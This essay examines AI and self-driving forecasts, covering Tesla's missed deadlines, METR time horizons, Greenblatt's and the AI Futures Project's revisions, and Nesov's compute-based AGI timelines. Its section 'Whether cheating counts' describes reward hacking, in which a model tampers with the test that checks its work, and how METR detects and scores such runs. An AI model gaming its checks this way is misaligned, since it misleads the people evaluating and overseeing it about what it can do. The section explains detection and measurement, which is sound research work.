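Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, opened driverless rides to the public near Phoenix in October 2020. It now provides more than 500,000 paid rides a week in the United States, according to Europa Press' *Tesla prevé que sus coches autónomos funcionen en todo el mundo*. When Tesla reached one million unsupervised miles in September 2026, Waymo was 200 million miles ahead, according to TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait*.

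Until 2020, a missed deadline by Tesla could mean that driverless cars were beyond anyone's technology. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a forecaster started with a 60% chance that driverless cars were feasible and a 50% chance that Tesla's approach would work if they were. Suppose also that a working approach had a 50% chance of meeting each deadline. The missed deadlines of 2017, 2018 and 2019 would lower her probability that Tesla's approach would work from 30% to 5%, and her probability that driverless cars were feasible at all from 60% to 46%.

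When Waymo succeeds, the chance that driverless cars are feasible rises to 100%. The chance that Tesla's approach will work also rises, from 5% to 11%, because infeasibility can no longer explain Tesla's misses. From then on, Tesla's misses affect only her estimate for Tesla's approach. Another miss in 2020 lowers that estimate to 6%, while the chance that driverless cars are feasible stays at 100%.

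The missed deadlines might reflect badly on Tesla's reliance on cameras. Waymo adds laser sensors that measure distance, and cash.ch's *Musk schwärmt nach Tesla-Gewinneinbruch von Robotern* reports that many experts don't consider cameras alone reliable enough. But Tesla's robotaxis now drive without monitors in parts of eight cities using only cameras, so that objection is weaker than it was in 2020, at least for limited areas.

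Tesla might instead have missed its deadlines because it promised a feature that would work in customers' cars almost anywhere, while Waymo runs its own fleet in selected cities. Waymo doesn't sell cars to the public, so it would fail the sleep test just as Tesla has. Its success shows that driverless taxis are possible in chosen places, but it is much weaker evidence that a car could drive anywhere on Earth. Tesla also limited its service to a few areas before it carried passengers without monitors.

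The missed deadlines may instead be the forecaster's fault. The cars improved a great deal between 2016 and 2026, and a less optimistic person watching the same progress could have predicted later dates.

### Eight misses with a common cause

In October 2016, Tesla said that all the cars it was making had the hardware they needed to drive themselves. In April 2026, Musk admitted that even cars with a later computer, Hardware 3, introduced in 2019, would never run FSD unsupervised, according to Teslarati's *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they've waited for*. In December he explained that Hardware 3's effective memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can move data in and out of memory, is only an eighth of its successor's. About 4 million owners are affected, according to UA.News.

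That successor reached customers in early 2023. If Musk is right about the hardware, no owner's car could have passed the sleep test by any deadline from 2017 to 2022, whatever software it ran. In that case, six of the eight misses shared a cause, and Ben was wrong to count them as separate trials of the cars Tesla sells now. If he counts only the deadlines of 2023 and 2025, the rule of succession gives 25% for 2026 and, after another miss, 20% for 2027.

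If Ben is asking whether Musk's deadlines come true, however, all eight misses count, because Musk set them all. That gives a 9% chance for 2027 if 2026 is also a miss. The two answers use the same rule and the same history, but they differ because which misses count depends on whether Ben is studying the computer or Musk.

In 2025, CleanTechnica's *Honest Thinking* described a "see-saw problem" with FSD, in which a new version improves in some respects and gets worse in others. If so, the usual assumption that later generations keep the abilities of earlier ones is doubtful here, and the version number is a poor guide to how close the cars are to driving themselves.

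### Why the case can mislead

Tesla's missed deadlines make a good case study because there are so many of them. A technology that arrived by its first or second deadline would not have left a long list of failures. Ben's success here is therefore weak evidence that counting failures works in general. The method would have done badly on FrontierMath's hardest tier, for example.

Musk seldom gave a probability, so Ann's 80% is also a guess at what a listener might take from his statements. Forecasters are calibrated if about 80% of the things they call 80% likely happen, but a chief executive speaking to investors has aims other than calibration. Wieczner (2018) counted at least 30 predictions about the timing of Tesla products at a single shareholders' meeting, where one investor asked about "Elon time". Musk's pay now depends partly on Tesla reaching 10 million active FSD subscriptions.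 In 2024, a judge dismissed a lawsuit by investors over his self-driving claims, accepting Tesla's argument that the statements were "corporate puffery", meaning vague optimism.

Musk has sometimes warned that his forecasts could be wrong. In July 2023, he predicted that FSD would be better than a human driver by the end of the year, then added that he had been wrong before and might be wrong again. His "99% confident" forecast for 2027 includes a probability, but a single forecast can't show whether he is calibrated. His record is good reason to discount his dates, but it doesn't show that Tesla's engineers would have missed by as much if they had been asked in private and paid for accuracy.

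## METR's time horizons: counting generations along a trend

Ben, who counted Tesla's missed deadlines, couldn't tell how close Tesla had come to meeting each one. METR's time horizons give AI forecasters some of the information he lacked. METR assigns a time horizon to each model it tests, and the longest horizons have risen fairly steadily since 2019. A forecaster can extend that trend to a threshold she cares about and count the model generations it would take to get there.

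### From task times to a horizon

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score the results. METR pays skilled professionals to complete most of the tasks as quickly as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times (one very slow person affects this less than an ordinary average). For tasks without a reliable human time, it uses estimates. METR then fits a curve that predicts the AI's chance of success from the human time.

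If t is the human time and H is the 50% horizon, the curve can be written as

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/H)ᵇ),

where b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = H the chance is one half. Setting the chance to 80% and solving for t gives

80% horizon = H ÷ 4^(1/b).

GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. Its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* when the model came out. These figures imply that b was about 0.8. On that curve, GPT-5 would still complete about a quarter of the tasks that take a person eight hours. Its 80% horizon was about two and a half doublings below its 50% horizon, so if horizons double every four months, a model reaches a given task length at 80% about ten months after one reaches it at 50%. A forecast of "month-long tasks" is therefore incomplete without a success rate.

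The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the AI works on it. AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human times are for someone new to the project, so an engineer who already knows the code might finish a "two-hour" task much sooner.

### Doublings, months and generations

The method takes three steps:

doublings needed = log₂(target ÷ current horizon),

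months needed = doublings needed × doubling time,

generations needed = months needed ÷ months between generations, rounded up.

In May 2026 the best 80% horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes. A target of one working month, or 167 hours, is 54 times as long, so reaching it would take 5.75 doublings.

The doubling time is harder to settle. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives current estimates of four months (Kokotajlo) and four and a half months (Lifland). These rates are for the 50% horizon or rely heavily on it, but METR has found very similar trends at 80%.

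| | Doubling every four months | Doubling every seven months |
|---|---|---|
| Months from May 2026 | 23 | 40 |
| Date | April 2028 | September 2029 |
| Generation, if one comes every six months | Fourth (3.8) | Seventh (6.7) |

If a generation came every two months instead, the capability would arrive in the 12th or 21st generation, but the date in each case would barely change. The interval between releases affects only the count, so a forecaster who wants a date can leave it out.

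The starting point should be as recent as possible, but it has to come from the same set of tasks as the trend. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set, Time Horizon 1.1, it re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had already measured. The new values mostly fell within the old margins of error. METR changed the tasks again in November 2026, adding much longer and more open-ended ones, so forecasters shouldn't compare a score from the new set directly with a trend fitted to the old one. A forecaster who has re-estimated scores can use the latest in the formula, and each doubling already gained shortens the remaining time by four or seven months.

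### One slope for every generation

If a forecaster thinks the four-month and seven-month rates are equally likely, she expects the capability to arrive in either the fourth generation or the seventh. Her conditional chances for the seven generations are 0, 0, 0, 50%, 0, 0 and 100%. If the fourth generation lacks the capability, she infers the seven-month rate, so the fifth and sixth have no chance and the seventh is certain.

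No constant chance per generation approximates this. A constant chance would have to be 15.9% to give the correct 50% chance of arrival within four generations. It would then give a 41% chance within three generations, when the true figure is zero, and only 70% within seven, when the true figure is 100%.

A mistake about the rate would average out over several generations if each generation had its own independent rate. Suppose that progress during each six-month interval is equally likely to be fast or slow, independently of the other intervals. The table compares that case with one in which all generations share a single rate.

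| Arrival by generation | One rate for all generations | A new rate for each generation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 50% | 6% |
| 5 | 50% | 50% |
| 6 | 50% | 98% |
| 7 | 100% | 100% |

The capability almost certainly arrives in the fifth or sixth generation when the rates are independent, because some fast intervals offset some slow ones, but it never arrives in those generations when the rate is shared. The average chance of a fast interval is the same in both columns, but a wrong guess about a shared rate makes the forecast wrong for every later generation, and the error grows each time.

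A single rate could prove too high or too low. *METR Time Horizons*, a post that put growth at about tenfold a year, predicted that it would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, because reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on tasks with a score) would by then take up a sizeable share of computing budgets, leaving less room to expand it quickly. Slower growth in compute would also lengthen the doubling time.

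The doubling time could also keep shrinking. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, starting from four months, the 5.75 doublings take 18 months instead of 23. At that rate, an unlimited number of doublings would fit into 40 months, because 4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … adds up to 40. Forecasters call such a trend superexponential. The argument for it is that an AI able to notice and correct its own mistakes can keep going on a task of any length, so at some point a longer task is hardly more difficult. METR compared several curves on models released up to March 2025, and a steady exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, which is one kind of superexponential curve. This result is weak evidence about much longer tasks, where people expect the effect to matter.

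### Learning from a score

If the first new generation comes out after six months, its horizon would still be far below 167 hours at either of the two equally likely rates. A forecaster who hears only that the model can't yet do month-long tasks therefore learns nothing about which rate is right and stays at 50% for each.

The model's score is more useful. The four-month rate predicts 8.8 hours and the seven-month rate predicts 5.6. Suppose the model scores 8.8 hours and the measurements have a standard error of half a doubling (a factor of about 1.4). A score of 8.8 is 2.3 times as likely under the four-month rate, so the probability of that rate rises to 70%. The conditional chance for the fourth generation also becomes 70%. For the second generation, the four-month rate predicts 24.8 hours and the seven-month rate predicts 10.2. If that model scores 24.8, the probability of the four-month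 rate passes 98%, assuming the two measurement errors are independent.

She would learn less from a noisier test. METR's time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, had a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, which implies a standard error of about 0.9 doublings. With that much noise, the first score of 8.8 hours would raise her probability of the fast rate only to 56%.

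Even a noisy score can give a forecaster reason to revise. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, when the best model's was about five. By 5 March, she thought her forecasts for software engineering looked much too low, because METR had estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). She didn't take that number literally, but going from five hours to 12 covers more than half of the doublings between five and 24. No model had reached 24 hours, so a forecaster who recorded only hits and misses would have had no reason to revise.

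### Greenblatt's forecasts for the end of 2028

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has both raised and lowered his estimate of the chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. By full automation he means that a company could fire all the humans doing this work and slow down by only about 5%.

At the start of 2025 he gave this a chance of around 25%. He saw reasonable arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have taken the 50% horizon to eight hours by August. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, nearly two doublings short of that. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he lowered the 25% to about 15%, and his chance for the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%.

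Greenblatt estimated that time horizons doubled every 135 days in 2025, compared with every 185 days in 2024 and every 210 days over the longer record, though he thought a single jump with OpenAI's o3 model might explain the difference. He expected a doubling about every 170 days from then on. At that rate, going from GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes to a working month would take four years. Getting there by the start of 2028 would require a doubling every 96 days on average, which he gave perhaps a 25% chance.

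A one-month time horizon would not have been enough for him either. Even allowing for AI speeding up its own development, he expected it to take more than a year to get from there to AI that could do all the engineering in AI research, and then another three to 18 months to automate the rest, including choosing what to study. That left too little time before 2029 unless something broke the trend.

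The trend from GPT-5 at 170 days per doubling gives a 50% horizon of about 4.8 hours in February 2026. The 12 hours for Opus 4.6 was well above that, and even the bottom of METR's wide interval was slightly above it. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Greenblatt raised his chance for the end of 2028 from about 15% to a bit below 30%. (A footnote makes it perhaps 26% for full automation, and 30% for a weaker milestone at which firing the human researchers would hurt a company less than going back to the AI of 2020.)

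One reason was that three models in a row beat his expectations. He could have put the first two, Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2, down to normal variation, but then Opus 4.6 did it too. If his forecasts had the right slope and their errors were independent, they should have been too high about as often as too low.

Greenblatt had also watched AI systems complete software projects that would take people months or years. In his own trials they did what looked like three to 12 months of useful work on each of two large projects. Both were easy to check, so the AI could repeatedly write tests, run them and fix what failed, and a bad decision along the way seldom ruined the project. He had expected the 50% horizon on such tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's. He now thought it was about 20 times as long, and that progress on these tasks had already become superexponential. In 2025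 he had given only a 10% or 15% chance that superexponential growth would double the average speed of progress before horizons reached a month.

Other evidence made Greenblatt more cautious. On a difficult AI research task, the same set-up made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress, mainly because the AI was poor at finding ideas and deciding which to pursue. He thought this judgment was improving much more slowly than the ability to carry out long tasks. He also warned that his numbers weren't very stable and could shift after more thought.

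GPT-5 and Opus 4.6 both failed to automate AI research. Laplace's rule of succession would lower the forecast after each failure. Greenblatt had never expected either model to succeed, so the failures themselves barely affected his forecast. He lowered it after one model scored below his expectations and raised it after the other scored above them.

### The AI Futures Project's revisions

The AI Futures Project is the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over coding and then improves itself to superintelligence during 2027. The group's forecast curve for the 80% horizon reached about four hours by the end of 2025. When GPT-5 came out with an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, a reader replying to tdo's post called this strong evidence against the curve, since no model that year seemed likely to be eight times better. The best model was still short of four hours in May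 2026, but by less than half a doubling.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised that figure to about 75%. At 65%, the step from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, before any adjustment for slower growth in compute and staff.

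The group's April update moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Lifland moved his own date by a similar amount. They had added new models and METR's new set of tasks, and shortened their estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

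Those last two changes have a large effect on the arithmetic. With plain doubling from 3 hours 6 minutes, a three-year task (at 2,000 working hours a year) is about 60 months away at 5.5 months per doubling, while a one-year task is about 37 months away at four months per doubling. The lower threshold accounts for six to nine months of the difference, and the faster rate for most of the rest. The group's own model is more complicated and lets the rate change. Nobody knows which horizon an automated coder would need, so revising the threshold is legitimate, but it means that a model's score can count twice, once as a data point on the trend and once as a reason to lower the threshold.

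By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead considered this a huge weakness (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). They weren't sure that any finite horizon corresponded to an automated coder, and they noted that people who disagree about superexponential growth can draw vastly different forecasts from the same data. They now preferred to estimate how much AI speeds up software engineers and extend that trend, though their dates hardly changed.

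Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their dates a great deal in November, after METR published an investigation of Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* took this to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, in even their most aggressive forecast, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4%. At that time, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. A company would rather have this AI and no human researchers than a team of the best human researchers and no AI. In November, all of the forecasters thought it would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development.

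Bayes' rule shows why one number can do this. Suppose they had put 90% on their model and 10% on a faster one under which the observed speed-up had a 50% chance (the 90/10 split and the 50% are invented). The observation would then raise the probability of the faster model from 10% to at least 58%.

That calculation assumes the observation is sound. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, citing trade secrets, so outsiders can't check most of it. According to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, if the true speed-up is near 1.3, the bottom of METR's range, it is about what Greenblatt had expected for 2026. Lifland and colleagues also ran several simple extrapolations, most of which pointed to the second half of 2027 or the first half of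 2028. At least two of these rely on data from Anthropic, so they could all be wrong together. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi agreed with the direction of the revision but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

### Where the scale runs out

In May 2026 METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its tasks. It has few very long tasks, and for many of those it has only an estimate of the human time. A target of 167 hours is about ten times that limit. The second score in the earlier example, 24.8 hours, nearly settled the question but is also above the limit. METR's measurements were therefore least reliable for the scores that would best separate a fast trend from a slow one.

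METR's November update was meant to help with this. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities kept improving exponentially on the extended set. But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

The human times are uncertain as well. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for failed human attempts and for tasks that few or no people had completed. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were less certain. A systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the four-month rate. A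 10% error in the doubling time would move the working-month forecast by only two months. The analysis couldn't test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which could make the doubling time wrong.

Each doubling of the time a task takes humans may also not add the same difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that it does. Difficulty hardly rose between two and 30 minutes, then climbed steadily. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A doubling time measured while models were progressing from two-minute to 30-minute tasks will be too short for longer tasks. The working-month forecast starts above 30 minutes, which helps, but it also extends far beyond the tasks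 in Fithian's data.

The slope can be checked against evidence from outside METR's tasks. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores predict the logarithm of a model's time horizon fairly well. Extending the trend in those scores gave a horizon of about 17 weeks by October 2028. Even assuming that the trend would continue, the 95% confidence interval ran from 2.6 to 30 weeks, or three and a half doublings.

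### Whether cheating counts

A model can get a passing score without doing the task, for instance by tampering with the test that checks its work. AI researchers call this reward hacking. METR looks for reward hacking in its runs using language models, keyword searches and human readers. Several people review suspicious runs before METR changes any scores.

How to score a confirmed case of a model taking a shortcut depends partly on what is being forecast. One reason to count it as a failure is that the work didn't get done. But the model might have completed the task honestly if the shortcut had been closed, so scoring it as a failure may understate what the model can do.

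Suppose that on tasks of a certain length a model succeeds without cheating in 40% of runs, cheats in 20% and fails in 40%. Its success rate is 40% if METR counts cheating as failure, 50% if it drops those runs, and 60% if it counts cheating as success. Depending on the rule, that length is above, at or below the model's 50% horizon. If the model's success rate falls with task length as steeply as GPT-5's, the strictest and most lenient rules give horizons that differ by a factor of 2.7, or about 1.4 doublings. At the four-month doubling rate, that is nearly six months of progress. Any of these rules is acceptable for forecasting if METR applies it to every model, but if newer models cheat more often than older ones, the choice also changes the trend's slope.

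### Clean tasks and real research

METR calls its tasks much cleaner than real work. They are self-contained, have clear instructions, and can be scored by a program. In METR's studies, AI systems did worse on messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check and reinforcement learning works well.

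The November update included tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on figures OpenAI released, says that the company's AI agents now complete 46% of its research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The 50% horizon on this work therefore seems to be under four hours, months after a model reached about 12 hours on METR's tasks. The agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time when writing code for the systems that run finished models.

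If horizons on real work are always ten times shorter than on METR's tasks, the correction is to add 3.3 doublings. At the four-month rate, this moves the forecast for a horizon of one working month from 23 months to 36. If the gap is widening, the trend's slope is also too steep for real work, and every later date forecast from it is too early.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is widening. He compared data from inside OpenAI and Google with extensions of METR's trend, and found that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the trend implies. The OpenAI percentages allow a rough check. A curve of METR's type through the midpoints of the two time bands puts the 50% horizon at about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in the later figures, while the 80% horizon rises only from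 about 13 minutes to 16. These are extrapolations from two points each, so the exact values mean little, but they show how a company can see rapid progress at 50% and very little at 80%. METR's finding that the two trends are alike may not hold for this kind of work.

The comparison is somewhat biased against the trend. OpenAI warns that its staff may have given the models different tasks as they improved. If those tasks are harder, success rates will understate the progress. Greenblatt thought in early 2026 that horizons on typical tasks inside AI companies were only two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks, and that the gap wasn't growing quickly.

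### Capabilities that appear abruptly

METR's trend averages over more than a hundred tasks, so it can rise smoothly while individual skills appear suddenly. A forecaster interested in one skill may get no warning from the average. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, looked for such a warning inside the model.

The skill was induction, in which part of an earlier sequence recurs and the model copies what followed it before. Models tend to acquire it abruptly during training. Earlier research had found that a component attending to the previous word or symbol forms first. Howe trained 30 small models that differed only in their random starting values, and recorded when each acquired the component and when it acquired the skill.

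Models that formed the component early also gained the skill early, with a rank correlation of 0.977 (1 would be a perfect match in order). This gave a median of 975 training steps' warning, about 15% of the run. The training loss, the usual measure of a model's errors, ranked the models equally well but gave only 50 steps' warning, when the change was already under way. Howe used half of the models to set a prediction interval 300 steps wide, and the skill appeared within it for all 15 of the others.

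Howe then held the rule fixed and tested it on new models. It was right for all ten models with a larger design and sparser repetition in the data, and for nine out of ten with a different artificial language. He also trained models that could never learn induction, because their data contained no repetition or because they had too few layers. The rule raised no false alarms on these.

The rule failed when Howe tried to break it. In a language where attending to the previous symbol is useful in itself, the component formed in all ten models that couldn't learn induction, so the rule gave ten false alarms. Combining the rule with an early behavioural sign of the skill removed them. The fixed gap of 975 steps also failed to hold when the speed of training changed, but a proportional rule did hold, in which the skill arrives at about 1.19 times the step of the first warning. The proportional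 rule passed a further test on five new models.

These results cover one skill in very small models, and the method requires knowing the skill's precursor beforehand. Nobody has identified a precursor for most of the abilities that forecasters care about, such as running a research project. A company training a leading model also has only one run to study, so it can't calibrate the rule on similar models or check for false alarms in models that lack the skill. Howe doesn't claim that the method works at that scale.

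Even if it did, the warning would come late in a training run. A forecaster could then put the chance that the model in training has the capability close to 0 or 100%, but she would still need a trend or other evidence to forecast later generations.

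## Nesov's forecast by tenfold increases in compute

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, asks how much compute developers will have and how likely each tenfold increase is to produce AGI. Davidson also counted trials by compute, but in steps of 1%, and he used little evidence besides past failures. Nesov judges the chances from what current models can do and how much past increases in compute improved them.

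### One forecast in two units

In 2025, Nesov gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, with models trained on ten times the compute of those then in use. A second tenfold increase would bring the total chance to 30% by about 2030. He expected growth in compute to slow sharply after that, so the next thousandfold increase would take until 2045. He put another 50% on the period of that increase and the remaining 20% on later dates, partly because governments might agree to pause AI development.

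These are the chances that the capability first arrives at each step, so they can be added together. The table shows them as conditional chances, assuming the first two steps take three years each.

| Increase in compute | Years | Percentage points | Chance of no AGI before this period | Conditional chance per tenfold increase | Conditional chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First tenfold | 2025–2027 | 10 | 100% | 10% | 3.5% |
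| Second tenfold | 2028–2030 | 20 | 90% | 22% | 8% |
| Next thousandfold | 2031–2045 | 50 | 70% | 34% | 8% |

The thousandfold increase contains three tenfold steps. Nesov's forecast leaves a 70% chance of no AGI by 2030 and a 20% chance of none by 2045, so the chance that all three steps fail, given no AGI by 2030, is 20 ÷ 70, or 29%. If each step is equally likely to succeed, each has a 66% chance of failure (the cube root of 29%) and a 34% chance of success. Repeating the original 10% for all five steps would give a 41% chance of AGI by 2045, about half of Nesov's 80%.

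The conditional chance per tenfold increase in compute rises from 22% to 34%, but the chance per year stays at 8%, because each increase takes three years before 2030 and five years afterwards. A yearly chance of 8% compounds to 22% over three years and 34% over five. If only compute mattered, each later increase would also have a 22% chance, and together they would add 37 percentage points instead of 50. The other 13 points can be attributed to the extra years, which give developers more time for what Nesov calls "schlep", or tedious practical work.

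The exact match between the two yearly figures is partly luck. If the second step ended in 2029 instead of 2030, the yearly chance would be 12% before that date and 7.5% after it.

A tenfold increase in compute that doesn't produce AGI has the same two effects as an empty drawer in the desk problem. If the first increase fails, the chance that the second will succeed rises from 20% to 22%, but the chance of AGI by 2045 falls from 80% to 78%. If the second also fails, the chance of AGI by 2045 falls to 71%.

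### Why the same compute doesn't give a fresh chance

Nesov puts most of his probability on breakthroughs nobody has foreseen, or on some ability improving much more than expected with enough compute. He thinks more compute makes two kinds of these discoveries possible. Some are easy to make at the new level of compute, so developers find them soon after reaching it, though they probably would not have found them earlier. Others also require new ideas, which take years to develop.

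Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new level of compute brings a 15% chance of an easy discovery in its first year, and that slower ideas add a 4% chance every year. The chance of reaching AGI is then 18% in the first year and 4% in each year after that. If a developer releases one model a year at this level, three releases have a 25% chance of producing AGI. Applying the first-year chance to all three releases would give 46%, which is too high because developers have already had their chance to find the easy discoveries by the time the second model is released.

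This is why Nesov put more of the later probability in the early 2030s, even though he didn't expect compute to grow faster then. If AGI still hasn't arrived after developers have worked with the compute of 2030 for a few years, that amount is less likely to be enough.

Some of this concentration comes from the arithmetic alone. Spreading the 50 percentage points evenly over 15 years would put the median in 2036. A constant 8% annual chance, conditional on AGI not having arrived yet, gives 5.6 points in 2031 but only 1.7 in 2045, because AGI is more likely to have arrived by then. This moves the median to around the start of 2035. Nesov's own median was slightly earlier, at about 2034.

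### The 2026 version

A reader later asked Nesov, apparently in early 2026, whether his forecast had changed. He said not notably, but he now put the median in 2032 or 2033. He gave about 10% to 2026 and 2027 combined, about 10% to each year from 2028 to 2032, notably less to each year from then until 2038, and less again after that.

He seems to have reached this figure by spreading the 50% probability before the median evenly over the years, which gives 10 percentage points a year. The table compares that with a constant conditional chance of 10%.

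| Period | Total, adding 10 points each time | Conditional chance this implies | Total with a constant 10% conditional chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026–2027 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 20% | 11% | 19% |
| 2029 | 30% | 12.5% | 27% |
| 2030 | 40% | 14% | 34% |
| 2031 | 50% | 17% | 41% |
| 2032 | 60% | 20% | 47% |

On the first reading, each year adds equal percentage points, so the conditional chance doubles by 2032. This reading reaches 50% at the end of 2031 and the second does so during 2033, so Nesov's median lies between those dates. The choice of reading also affects what "notably less" means after 2032. On the first reading, a drop from 10 points a year to 8 would leave the conditional chance for 2033 at 20%, because only 40 points remain.

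Nesov had not become more optimistic about AI automating routine research. That prospect gave him a clearer idea of how AGI might arrive by 2027, but he didn't think it made AGI by then more likely. He had learned that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks could bring even fairly small models to gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He now thought it more likely that AI companies would earn $100 billion a year before 2030, enough to pay for training systems drawing two to five gigawatts of power.

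### Whether compute growth will slow

Both versions assume that compute will grow more slowly after about 2030, mainly because of cost. Nesov estimated in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* that the largest training systems cost $4–5 billion in 2024 and would cost $22–35 billion in 2026. The 2026 systems would cost about six times as much and provide 14 times the compute. If costs kept growing at that rate, a system would cost $150 billion in 2028 and $900 billion in 2030. If spending stopped rising, compute would grow only as fast as hardware became cheaper, or about 2.2-fold every two years. A tenfold increase would then take nearly six years instead of less than two. In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov concluded that repeating this decade's growth in pre-training compute would take until about 2050, unless AI became a transformative commercial success by about 2029.

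One reader objected that this calculation depended on chip makers' profit margins, which might collapse if demand stopped growing. Nesov answered that margins make up at most about 60% of a system's cost, so removing them entirely would shorten the roughly 22 years needed for a 2,000-fold increase by less than three years.

The same reader also estimated growth by counting chips instead of dollars. If chip production grew 1.3-fold a year and chip efficiency grew 1.2-fold, compute would grow about 1.56-fold a year. Nesov had started from 1.4-fold, with spending held constant. He then allowed spending to grow 1.1-fold a year, because today's largest technology companies can spend more than the biggest builders of the dot-com boom could, and this raised his figure to about 1.54. The two had seen each other's numbers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates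 would be. Either rate gives a tenfold increase about every five years, as in Nesov's 2025 forecast.

Another reader thought the slowdown could be worse, because making chips more efficient takes growing research budgets, and those might stop growing along with chip sales. Nesov agreed that this would deepen the slowdown. He also expected spending to go through a painful bust in the early 2030s, then grow faster from a lower base.

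Benjamin Todd of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours argued in 2025 that several limits would take effect between about 2028 and 2032. He expected training runs costing $10 billion by 2028, which the largest technology companies could afford. Another tenfold increase in scale would require hundreds of billions of dollars of investment, and the one after that would require trillions. AI chips would already use about 4% of American electricity by 2028, so ten times as many would need 40%. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the leading AI chips, could comfortably produce five times as many, but producing 50 times as many would be a huge challenge. The supply of researchers would also run short. OpenAI had grown from about 300 employees to 3,000 in four years, a rate that no field can sustain for long.

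Todd estimated that if compute and algorithms improved by only 50% a year, another leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take over 14 years instead of two and a half. He seems to mean that their combined growth is 50%; if each improved by 50%, the leap would take about half as long. He gave roughly even odds to AI with transformative effects by around 2030 and to a slowdown, though he said his estimate could be from 30% to 80% depending on the day. Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research in 2025, also thought growth in compute would probably begin to slow in about four years.

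All these arguments are weakest on revenue, because AI could pay for its own expansion if it earned enough. In his 2026 comment, Nesov thought even a trillion dollars a year was plausible before 2030–2032. That would fund systems of 30 to 50 gigawatts, but he thought suppliers would need until the mid-2030s to build one. Better chips also reduce the power needed. Nesov had expected growth to require five-gigawatt systems by 2028 or 2029, and no single system of that size seemed to be planned. But Nvidia had designed its next chips for less precise arithmetic, which made them two to four times as productive per gigawatt as he had expected, so two gigawatts would be enough.

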